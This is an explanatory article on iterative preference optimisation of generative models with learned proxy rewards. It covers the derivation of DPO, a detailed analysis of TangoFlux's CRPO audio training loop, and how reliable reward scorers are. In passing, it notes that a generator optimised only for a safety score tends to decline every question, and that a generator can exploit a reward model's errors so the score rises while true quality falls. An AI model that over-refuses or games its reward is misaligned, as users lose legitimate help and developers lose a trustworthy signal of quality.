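# Iterative online preference optimisation of generative models with learned proxy rewards

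## What the method is and the ideas it rests on

Iterative online preference optimisation fine-tunes a generative model, such as a chatbot or a text-to-audio system, on comparisons between its own outputs. The model being trained, called the generator here and the policy in many papers, produces several outputs for each prompt in a set. A second model, which researchers trained beforehand to rate quality, scores every output. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outputs for each prompt form a preference pair, the winner and the loser. Fine-tuning on thousands of these pairs makes winners more probable relative to losers. This completes one round and produces a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the generator's weights), which generates the outputs for the next round.

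Researchers call the score a proxy reward because it stands in for the judgement of the people who will read, hear or look at the output. They use a proxy because every round changes the generator and so requires judgements of new outputs. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, sampled four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, giving 80,000 responses to score in a single round. A reward model can score that many while the experiment runs, but a panel of annotators cannot. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, also give cost as their reason for using a proxy. They conjecture that it works because a model that judges outputs usually generalises better than one that produces them, so the scorer's feedback can still improve the generator.

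The best AI judges are impractical for the same reason. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment experiments, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 is the expert judge. Training directly on Opus's scores would give the best performance one could hope for, but the paper calls this not practically tractable. A copy of Haiku scores the plans instead, guided by written feedback from Opus.

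### What the generator computes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi$ denotes the generator as a probability distribution over outputs. Anyone with the weights can compute the exact log-probability that $\pi$ assigns to any response, including one that a different model wrote.

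Many generators of images, sound and video are instead diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts its account from a process that gradually turns data into noise, which a diffusion model learns to reverse. During training, the network receives a real recording or picture mixed with a known amount of random noise and learns to predict the noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) trained its network this way after predicting the clean data directly gave worse samples in early experiments. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the text prompt as an extra input at every step.

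Flow matching keeps the journey from noise to data but changes what the network predicts. In the compact form that *ReflexFlow* (2025) gives, a straight line joins a data sample $x_*$ to a draw of noise $\epsilon$, and the network $v_\theta$ predicts the velocity along that line:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_*+t\,\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x_*)\big\|^2$$

The target velocity, noise minus data, is constant along any one line. To generate a sample, the model starts at $t=1$ and follows its learned velocity back to $t=0$ in small steps. This path can bend because many lines cross at the same point, and a network trained with a squared-error loss learns the average of their velocities. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) treats diffusion as one case of this framework, with its own way of interpolating between noise and data.

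Unlike language models, diffusion and flow-matching models need a lot of computation to obtain the log-probability of a finished output. This difference is important for preference training because the standard preference loss is built entirely from log-probabilities. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies it as the obstacle to applying that loss to images.

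### From preferences to a training loss

The derivation starts with a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank competitors from the results of their matches, gives each output a hidden score $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

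Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt does not change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine an absolute level of quality. The usual way to build a reward model is to fit $r$ to human comparisons by maximum likelihood. Giving each output a single number is a simplification, because it cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Dong and colleagues defend it only as a useful approximation.

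With a reward in hand, the obvious course would be to maximise it. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out where that leads: a generator that maximises only a safety score tends to decline every question. A learned reward also has errors, and a generator under enough pressure moves towards them, until the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls (over-optimisation). The standard objective therefore charges for distance from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the generator as it stood before preference training:

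$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the generator in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the generator's answers by preventing collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

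This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same outputs, so they combine into one average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective becomes $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best generator.

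The best generator is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. At $\beta=1$, the better answer gets 73% of the probability. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. An output that the reference model never produces stays at probability zero, however high its reward.

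Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, avoids the sum by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives, for each prompt and output,

$$r=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log Z\right)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the probability of a human choice, written entirely in terms of two generators. Now put the trainable generator $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and let $h_\theta(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for an output $y$, which is positive if training has made that output more probable and negative if less. Fitting by maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$:

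$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Training usually begins with the generator as a copy of the reference model. Both values of $h_\theta$ are then zero, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. At $\beta=0.1$, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's raises the implied chance of a correct choice only from 50% to 53%, so the loss can still fall a long way. The gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with most weight on pairs that the generator still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

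DPO was attractive in 2023 because it needed no separate reward model. The iterative loop reintroduces one to label the pairs and keeps DPO as a simple and stable way to train on them. DPO's derivation assumes that labels are probabilistic, like human choices, so either output can win when the two are close. Always labelling the higher-scoring output as the winner breaks this assumption, because the same output wins every time, however close the scores. Widening the gap between the implicit rewards of the winner and loser then always lowers the loss on that pair. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite gap, and how far the generator moves depends on the length of training as well as $\beta$.

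### Offline, in rounds, fully online, and reinforcement learning

The DPO loss can be computed on any preference pair, regardless of where the two outputs came from. Practitioners can therefore use it in several regimes, which papers often conflate with one another and with reinforcement learning.

| Regime | Source of the outputs | When new outputs arrive | What the update uses |
|---|---|---|---|
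| Offline training | Other models, or the generator before training | Never | Which output won |
| Round-based training | The newest checkpoint | After each round | Which output won |
| Fully online training | The current generator | At every training step | Which output won |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | The current generator, or one a few steps old | Every step or every few steps | The score itself |

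Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, distinguish DPO regimes by $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the sampler to the newest weights. Training is offline at $s=\infty$ and fully online at $s=1$. They also ran $s=5$, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. A classic round is longer still, with a full pass over the pairs before any new sampling. Long intervals are practical because many machines can generate outputs in parallel without waiting for the trainer.

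Collecting new data during training matters because the generator drifts away from the data it started with. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic training run in which the trained model gave its responses, on average, more than $e^{25}$ times the probability that the starting model gave them. A dataset collected at the start contains few examples of what such a model writes.

Reinforcement learning uses the size of each output's reward, whereas plain DPO uses only which output in a pair scored higher. The most widely used algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), raise or lower the probability of each sampled output according to how far its reward is above or below a baseline. In GRPO the baseline is the mean reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt, so an output far above the mean changes the weights more than one just above it.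 PPO also needs more memory than DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that classic reinforcement learning from human feedback holds four models in memory at once, while DPO holds two.

Writers use the terms "on-policy" and "online" inconsistently. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" data come from the current version of the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that writers on preference tuning also apply the term to samples from the checkpoint from before preference training, which are offline data by the definitions above. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes iterative DPO as on-policy, and Dong and colleagues call their round-based recipe "online". The safest way to interpret a particular experiment is to check how old the sampled checkpoint was when training used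 its outputs.

### How the method came about

Repeated sampling and scoring is older than DPO. Earlier methods drew many outputs per prompt and fine-tuned the generator only on the one with the highest reward (best-of-N), so it learned nothing from the rest. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023 as an offline method, and within months other groups were running it in repeated rounds.

Xu and colleagues introduced the name "Iterative DPO" that December. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human comparisons, sampled four responses per prompt from it, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained again on the old and new pairs. The win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by a language model, rose from 50.2% to 53.6%. The second round also added 20,000 new prompts, so the gain can't be attributed to fresher samples alone. In the same month,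 Xiong and colleagues argued for iteration on theoretical grounds. They argued that offline methods can find the best generator only if their dataset covers the whole space of prompts and responses, which is infeasible when the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) dropped the external scorer and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model grade its own responses out of five. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% before any DPO to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Fully online training followed within weeks. In Online AI Feedback, a language model picks the better of two newly generated responses at every training step, again because human labels cost too much (*Preference Tuning with Human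 Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024).

Diffusion-DPO, introduced in late 2023, adapted DPO to image diffusion models, for which the log-probabilities it needs are unavailable. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), it treats the whole path from noise to image as the output, bounds the DPO loss on that path with Jensen's inequality, and then substitutes denoising errors for log-probabilities. The generator lowers the loss by improving its noise predictions, relative to the reference model, more on the winner than on the loser. D3PO is a close relative that differs mainly in the source of its half-noisy images. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that D3PO takes them from the model's own generation process, while Diffusion-DPO adds noise to finished images. TangoFlux, a text-to-audio model from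 the end of 2024, runs the full loop with a flow-matching generator. Its proxy reward is a CLAP score, which measures the similarity between a prompt and a clip using a model trained to match texts with sounds.

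## One complete run: TangoFlux, a text-to-audio model

TangoFlux turns a short description into up to 30 seconds of sound. Its training loop, CLAP-Ranked Preference Optimization (CRPO), follows the basic method closely, with five rounds and a CLAP model as the scorer. *TANGOFLUX* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work out the resources each round uses, and compares the loop with several alternatives.

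### How a round works

The generator has 515 million trainable parameters. It uses flow matching to produce a compressed representation of sound, which a separate frozen network converts into 44.1 kHz stereo audio. The developers first trained the generator on about 400,000 captioned recordings from the WavCaps dataset, then on 45,000 from the smaller AudioCaps dataset. The first round starts from the resulting checkpoint, TangoFlux-base.

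The prompts are the 45,000 AudioCaps training captions, such as "Beeping with some clicking until the beep turns into one long continuous beep". Each round draws 20,000 of them at random, and the current checkpoint generates five clips for each. CLAP converts the caption and each clip into vectors, and a clip's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the caption's. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring clips for each caption become the preference pair.

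Training then runs for eight epochs over the 20,000 pairs. If the batch size of 48 counts pairs, a round takes about 3,300 weight updates. The loss is a flow-matching version of DPO with an anchor term on the winning clip. The checkpoint after the eighth epoch generates the clips for the next round. Hung and colleagues stopped after five rounds because performance had levelled off.

declare-lab, the research group that publishes TangoFlux, has released all 100,000 pairs and notes that some prompts recur across rounds. The overlap should be large. If each round draws independently, about 44% of its prompts will also appear in the next round, and all five rounds together will cover about 42,600 different captions. The new data in each round are therefore new clips, often for old prompts. TangoFlux-base had also already trained on the real recordings that belong to those captions.

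Sampling takes a lot of computing time. Each round needs 100,000 clips, and TangoFlux takes 3.7 seconds to generate one on an Nvidia A40 graphics card, using 50 steps from noise to sound. A single card generating clips one at a time would need about 103 hours per round, or 514 hours for the whole run. Generating clips in batches should reduce this, but requesting shorter clips would not, because the model always computes a full 30-second representation and fills the unused part with silence. Whether the loop is practical depends on the generator's speed. Tango 2, an earlier text-to-audio model, takes 22.8 seconds per clip and would need over 630 hours per round.

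Generating more clips per prompt brings little benefit after the first few. In a one-round test, the CLAP score on held-out prompts was 0.443 with two clips per prompt, 0.453 with five and 0.455 with ten. Going from five to ten doubled the number of clips to generate and raised the score by only 0.002, although the Fréchet distance, a measure of realism explained below, improved from 79.1 to 77.

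### What five rounds changed

Hung and colleagues tested the model on 886 AudioCaps captions that it had not trained on. Most of their measures compare the generated clips with the real recordings for the same captions.

| Measure | What it captures | Better | Base | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP score | Match between caption and clip | Higher | 0.431 | 0.480 |
| Fréchet distance (OpenL3) | Gap between generated and real clips as groups, at 48 kHz | Lower | 80.2 | 75.1 |
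| Fréchet distance (PANNs) | The same kind of gap, at 16 kHz | Lower | 20.7 | 20.3 |
| Kernel audio distance | Another measure of the gap between the groups | Lower | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Label KL | Disagreement between the sounds that an automatic tagger detects in the generated and real clips | Lower | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Inception score | How distinct and varied the clips are | Higher | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Every measure improved, with the CLAP score rising by 11% and the OpenL3 Fréchet distance and label KL each falling by about 6%. The label KL is a KL divergence between two sets of sound labels and does not measure the generator's distance from its reference model.

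Comparisons with other systems are less useful for judging the loop, because TangoFlux-base was far ahead of Tango 2 on OpenL3 Fréchet distance before any preference training. Tango 2 scored 108.4 on that measure. Hung and colleagues write that the final model beats earlier systems on all but two measures, on which they say Tango 2 is better. But their results also show EzAudio-XL well ahead on kernel audio distance, at 0.15 against 0.60 for TangoFlux.

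An earlier version of *TANGOFLUX*, the 2024 preprint by Hung, Majumder and colleagues, reports separate results for captions that describe several sounds. TangoFlux's lead over other systems in CLAP score is larger on these captions, and Hung and colleagues take this as a sign that it handles complex instructions well. The loop seems to contribute little to this larger lead. From base to final model, the CLAP score rose by 0.050 on captions with several sounds and by 0.049 on the full test set, while label KL improved by only 0.03 on those captions, compared with 0.07 on the full set.

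### How far to trust the CLAP score

The largest percentage gain is in CLAP score, the measure closest to what the loop optimises. Hung and colleagues used one CLAP checkpoint to rank clips during training and another to evaluate the results, which is better than using the same one twice. But both checkpoints come from the same public release, and their names, 630k-audioset-best and 630k-audioset-fusion-best, suggest they are closely related. They probably share many errors, in which case a generator that learned to exploit one would also score well on the other. *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation* (2026), which trains TangoFlux with reinforcement learning, gets its best CLAP score when CLAP is the only reward. Takano, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-CLAP* that CLAP scores correlate only weakly with human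 ratings.

To support the use of CLAP as a proxy reward, Hung and colleagues ran a best-of-N test without further training, selecting clips with the same CLAP checkpoint they used in training.

| N | TangoFlux: CLAP score | Label KL | Fréchet distance | Tango 2: CLAP score | Label KL | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 1.15 | 75.0 | 0.447 | 1.11 | 108.4 |
| 5 | 0.494 | 1.14 | 74.3 | 0.467 | 1.05 | 108.8 |
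| 10 | 0.499 | 1.08 | 75.8 | 0.474 | 1.08 | 108.4 |
| 15 | 0.502 | 1.11 | 75.1 | 0.473 | 1.06 | 108.7 |

The rise in CLAP score mainly shows that the two checkpoints score clips similarly. The fall in label KL is better evidence because the tagger is a separate model. This fall shows that clips with high CLAP scores do tend to contain the right sounds. The effect is small and uneven, and the Fréchet distance barely changes. Hung and colleagues conclude that selection by CLAP improves the match to the text without harming quality or diversity. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but they are not evidence that CLAP can recognise better sound.

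In *SCORE*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on EzAudio. Selecting clips by CLAP raised the CLAP score by 10.8% but production quality, as predicted by a separate model, by only 1.4%. They also asked an audio language model whether each clip contained what the caption described. The average probability of a yes rose from 90.1% to 91.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points across three runs. However, the Fréchet distance fell from 18.9 to 15.8, a much clearer gain in realism than TangoFlux's.

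It would have been useful to run best-of-N on TangoFlux-base as well, to see how many clips the base model needs to generate for the best one to match a single clip from the trained model. That would show how much the five rounds of training helped compared with simply sampling more.

### Other preference datasets, and what listeners heard

Hung and colleagues also trained TangoFlux-base for one round on each of two existing datasets. Both contain clips from Tango, the 866-million-parameter predecessor of Tango 2.

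*Tango 2* (Majumder, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, Audio-Alpaca, which has 15,025 pairs. Some of the losing clips are weaker attempts at the same caption. For others, GPT-4 altered the caption, for instance by swapping the order of two events, and Tango generated a clip from the altered text. The dataset keeps only pairs in which two CLAP checkpoints both scored the winner sufficiently above the loser. CRPO uses one of these checkpoints as its reward, so the scoring behind Audio-Alpaca and CRPO partly overlaps.

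For *BATON*, Liao, Han and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write captions that combine two or three sounds, edited some by hand, and generated five clips for each of the 962 captions. Human annotators then marked 2,763 of the clips as matching the caption or not, or skipped them. Hung and colleagues paired matching clips with non-matching clips for the same caption. Five clips can form at most six such pairs, so the dataset yields at most about 3,000 pairs.

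The next table compares the resulting checkpoints. The last two columns show human ratings of clips for 50 AudioCaps test captions. The ratings are in standard deviations from each rater's average, which corrects for some raters being more generous than others.

| Checkpoint | CLAP score | Fréchet distance | Label KL | Sound quality | Relevance to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.431 | 80.2 | 1.22 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
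| One round on BATON | 0.437 | 80.5 | 1.20 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| One round on Audio-Alpaca | 0.448 | 80.0 | 1.20 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| One round of CRPO | 0.453 | 79.1 | 1.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Five rounds of CRPO | 0.480 | 75.1 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

One round of CRPO beats both datasets on every measure, but its lead over Audio-Alpaca is narrow on the automatic ones. Hung and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars, so readers have to estimate the noise from other numbers in the paper. Tango 2's CLAP score is listed as both 0.447 and 0.443, apparently at the same settings. In the best-of-N test, TangoFlux's Fréchet distance fluctuated by up to 1.5 with no trend. A lead of 0.005 in CLAP score and 0.9 in Fréchet distance could therefore easily be chance. The gains from base to final model are much larger than these fluctuations, but we can't tell from a single training run how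 much the result would vary if someone repeated the whole loop.

The comparison is also weak evidence about iteration, because a single round of CRPO is offline training on a fixed set of clips from TangoFlux-base. That set differs from the other two datasets in size, captions and labelling, and in using the model's own clips. Any of these differences could explain the result, which Hung and colleagues present as a win over static datasets. BATON's use of Tango's clips may explain why it improved relevance but lowered sound quality. Its annotators judged only whether a clip matched its caption, and Tango's clips are much further from real recordings than those of TangoFlux-base, with a Fréchet distance of 107.9 against 80.2.

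The ratings are the best evidence that the loop improved the model in ways people can hear. The 2024 preprint had only a comparison of whole systems, on 50 difficult prompts that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. TangoFlux came first for both quality and relevance, but the systems differed in architecture and training data, and TangoFlux-base was not among them. The 2026 version added the ratings in the table above, which compare checkpoints of the same model.

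If at least four people rated every clip, as in the test of whole systems, each checkpoint received at least 200 ratings, and the standard error of a difference between two checkpoints is roughly 0.1. The final model beats the base by 0.23 on quality and 0.39 on relevance, so the improvement is probably real. It beats the one-round checkpoint by only 0.05 and 0.11, so most of the improvement listeners heard came in the first round, and the later rounds may have added little that they could notice. In contrast, nearly 80% of the improvement in Fréchet distance came in the later rounds.

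Hung and colleagues also convert the ratings into Elo scores, a system from chess that ranks players by who beats whom. The differences look larger on this scale. The final model leads the base by 267 points on relevance, which usually means winning about 82% of comparisons, whereas a gap of 0.39 standard deviations would normally mean winning about 61%. The two methods also rank BATON and Audio-Alpaca in opposite orders on relevance, so the Elo scores are a poor guide to the size of small differences.

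### New clips against reused clips

To test whether fresh samples matter, Hung and colleagues compared five rounds of training on new clips generated before each round with five rounds on the same pairs. With reused pairs, the CLAP score and inception score peaked in the second round and then declined, while label KL rose sharply. By the fifth round, all three were worse than after the first. With new clips, the CLAP score kept rising until the fourth round, and label KL trended downwards.

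This is the clearest evidence in the paper for sampling repeatedly, but the reused-pairs version differs from ordinary offline DPO in its reference model. Ordinary DPO keeps the reference fixed, and the push on a pair weakens as the generator learns to separate winner from loser. Here the newest checkpoint became the reference at the start of every round, which reset the measured gap between winner and loser to zero, so training pushed the same two clips apart again at full strength. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that updating the reference while keeping the data may have weakened the reference's restraining effect.

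The two versions also used different amounts of data. Over five rounds, the reused-pairs version made 40 passes over 20,000 pairs, while the version with new clips made eight passes over each of 100,000 pairs and saw about twice as many captions. Some of the second version's advantage may therefore come from more varied data, regardless of which checkpoint generated it. The paper doesn't include a run that generates all 100,000 pairs from TangoFlux-base at the start, which would have separated this effect from that of using newer checkpoints. It also doesn't include a run with a fixed reference, which would have shown how much harm the resets did.

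Hung and colleagues suggest that over-optimisation caused the decline. But the CLAP score fell along with the other measures, and over-optimisation would normally have kept it rising. Overfitting to 20,000 pairs would also fit the results. Scores from the CLAP checkpoint that ranked the training clips could help distinguish the two explanations, but the published curves use only the evaluation checkpoint.

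Hung and colleagues also ran a small test of reinforcement learning, using GRPO on a fixed set of 100,000 clips from TangoFlux-base to save computation. The resulting model had a CLAP score of 0.448, against 0.453 for one round of CRPO, and its label KL of 1.26 was worse than the base model's 1.22. This test has a similar limitation because GRPO had no fresh samples to learn from, so the result is weak evidence of how it would compare with CRPO in normal use.

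## The proxy reward that scores the samples

TangoFlux ranks its clips by CLAP score, but any model that turns an output into a number can serve as the scorer. The loop uses only the order of outputs for the same prompt, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter, and neither does an error that shifts all of a generator's scores equally. A good scorer ranks one generator's attempts at the same prompt in the order that people would.

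| Kind of scorer | How it produces a number | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity, such as CLAP | Cosine of the angle between the prompt's vector and the output's vector | Recordings with captions |
| Reward model | A small output layer on top of a language or audio model | Human choices between two outputs |
| Rating predictor | A network estimates the mark that raters would give | Marks on a fixed scale |
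| Speech recogniser | Share of words in the transcript that differ from the script | Transcribed speech |
| Speaker encoder | Similarity between the vectors of the generated voice and the target voice | Recordings labelled by speaker |
| Large model as judge | A prompt asks for a mark, or for a yes or no | General text, sometimes with examples of judging |
| Implicit reward | How much more probable DPO has made the output | The preference pairs used for DPO |

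### What the scores measure

CLAP models are trained to match recordings with captions, not to judge whether a clip sounds good, which may help explain the weak correlation with human ratings that Takano and colleagues found. The order of events is another likely weakness. "A dog barks, then a car passes" and the reverse mention the same sounds, so CLAP can distinguish them only if the single vector it computes for each clip and each caption encodes their order. Audio-Alpaca includes losing clips made from reordered captions, but its filter on CLAP scores would have discarded the ordering mistakes that CLAP does not detect.

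Speech recognisers and speaker encoders measure narrower properties more reliably, but a flat, robotic reading can still get a perfect transcript. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *SongBench* that the rate of pronunciation errors in a song is a poor measure of its artistic quality.

Rating predictors are trained to estimate quality directly. For *SongEval*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 16 musically trained raters for 2,399 songs, nearly all AI-generated. Four raters scored each song from one to five on coherence, memorability, natural vocal phrasing, clear structure and overall musicality. They then trained a network to predict these ratings from the audio. On held-out songs, the network's musicality scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the raters' scores.

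Audiobox-Aesthetics, a predictor from Meta, covers speech, music and other sounds. It scores production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment and content usefulness. The average correlations of these scores with the SongEval raters ranged from 0.41 for complexity to 0.66 for usefulness. This comparison favours the SongEval predictor, which had trained on marks from the same panel. When Wu and colleagues tested the SongEval predictor on 352 songs from a different mix of generators, with new expert raters, its correlation for musicality was 0.70.

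A large model used as a judge needs no new preference data, but its scores can be too coarse. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had language models score their own responses from zero to five. They suspect that this scale could not distinguish between responses that were all fairly good. One remedy is to ask the judge whether a response is good and use the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the score, which can take any value between zero and one.

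### Training a pairwise ranker

TuneJury (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is an open reward model that takes a prompt and a music clip and outputs a score $s$. It uses two pretrained models, CLAP and the music model MERT, whose weights are kept fixed. CLAP produces one vector for the prompt and one for the audio, and MERT produces a second audio vector. A network with 2.8 million trainable parameters computes $s$ from these three vectors.

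During training, the network scores both clips in a pair, and the difference gives the predicted chance that a listener prefers clip A:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(s(A)-s(B)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\,y\log P-(1-y)\log(1-P)$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the listener chose A, 0 if the listener chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. This logistic loss is the Bradley–Terry fit described earlier, with ties added. Because the audio vectors can be computed in advance, training takes minutes on one graphics card.

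The data are 21,800 pairs from four public sources, of which 17,554 went into training.

| Source | Pairs | Who judged | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 15,600 | Crowdworkers | 67.4% |
| SongEval | 2,986 | Expert raters | 90.8% |
| MusicPrefs | 2,515 | Crowdworkers | 71.8% |
| Music Arena | 699 | Visitors to a public comparison site | 80.0% (only 20 pairs) |
| All | 21,800 | | 70.9% |

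SongEval has ratings rather than comparisons, so Kim and colleagues built pairs from songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point. Excluding pairs with closer ratings made the ranking easier. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a competition entry that used TuneJury, gives the overall accuracy as 70.3%, probably for a different checkpoint.

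A version of TuneJury that used only CLAP's audio vector reached 70.5%, the same as the full design retrained the same way. CLAP's audio vectors therefore contain much information about what listeners like, but their cosine similarity with the caption's vector does not capture it.

### What 70% accuracy means for the labels

If a scorer with 70% accuracy labelled the 20,000 pairs in one TangoFlux round, it would pick the wrong winner in about 6,000. Some of these errors would reflect differences in taste. If 70% of listeners prefer clip A, a scorer that always picks the majority's choice will still disagree with 30% of individual votes. Two of TuneJury's developers tried to predict 30 Music Arena votes and got 19 and 21 right, although they agreed with each other on 26. Thirty votes are too few to establish a limit on accuracy, but a careful human may not do much better than 70%.

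The effect of the remaining errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors largely cancel out, so 14,000 correct labels against 6,000 wrong ones still push the generator in the right direction, though less strongly. Systematic errors accumulate. For example, if the scorer tends to favour clips with voices, thousands of pairs will push the generator towards adding voices.

Accuracy also depends on the gap between the two scores. In the tenth of its test pairs with the smallest gaps (below 0.13), TuneJury was right 46% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 97% in the tenth with the largest gaps (above 2.64). The loop benefits because it pairs the best and worst of several samples, which have a larger gap than two picked at random. But samples from one generator for one prompt tend to be more alike than the clips in TuneJury's test set, which come from many systems.

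In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested how much noise the loop can tolerate. They flipped a share of the preference labels, trained a reward model on them, and used it for three rounds of DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. A larger reward model served as the gold reward. The table shows how often it scored the trained model's responses above those of the starting model.

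| Labels flipped | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 78% | 84% |
| 30% | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| 45% | 24% | 19% | 17% |

With 30% of the reward model's training labels flipped, the loop still improved the generator, but more slowly. With 45% flipped, it made the generator much worse, while offline DPO on the same noisy labels ended at 52%, about where it started. A reward model trained on many randomly flipped labels can average out some of the noise, so it may mislabel a smaller share of the loop's pairs than was flipped in its training data. The result therefore does not show that the loop would work with 30% of its own pairs mislabelled.

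### Telling apart samples from one generator

A scorer can do well on a benchmark just by recognising which generator is better. Kim and colleagues compared six scorers on 1,340 Music Arena votes, and the SongEval predictor came first with 73.9%, ahead of TuneJury at 71.9% and Audiobox-Aesthetics at 67.4%. Wu and colleagues then tested the SongEval predictor on songs from two generators, LeVo and Suno, using expert preferences as the correct answers.

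| Songs compared | SongEval predictor | SongBench predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One from LeVo, one from Suno | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Both from Suno | 55.1% | 62.2% |
| Both from LeVo | 43.5% | 64.1% |

The loop relies on comparisons like those in the last two rows, where the SongEval predictor did no better than chance. The percentages are consistent with just under 100 pairs per row, so each has a standard error of four or five points, and the SongEval predictor's drop of at least 27 points is too large to be noise. SongBench's own predictor had an advantage because it was trained on songs from both generators.

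Part of the problem is a ceiling effect. The SongEval predictor gave three successive versions of Suno average scores of 4.45, 4.45 and 4.44 out of five, which leaves little room to distinguish good songs from better ones. TuneJury also ranks systems more reliably than individual clips. Its average scores for the systems in AIME have a rank correlation of 0.98 with how often listeners chose each one, but it ranks only 67% of individual AIME pairs correctly.

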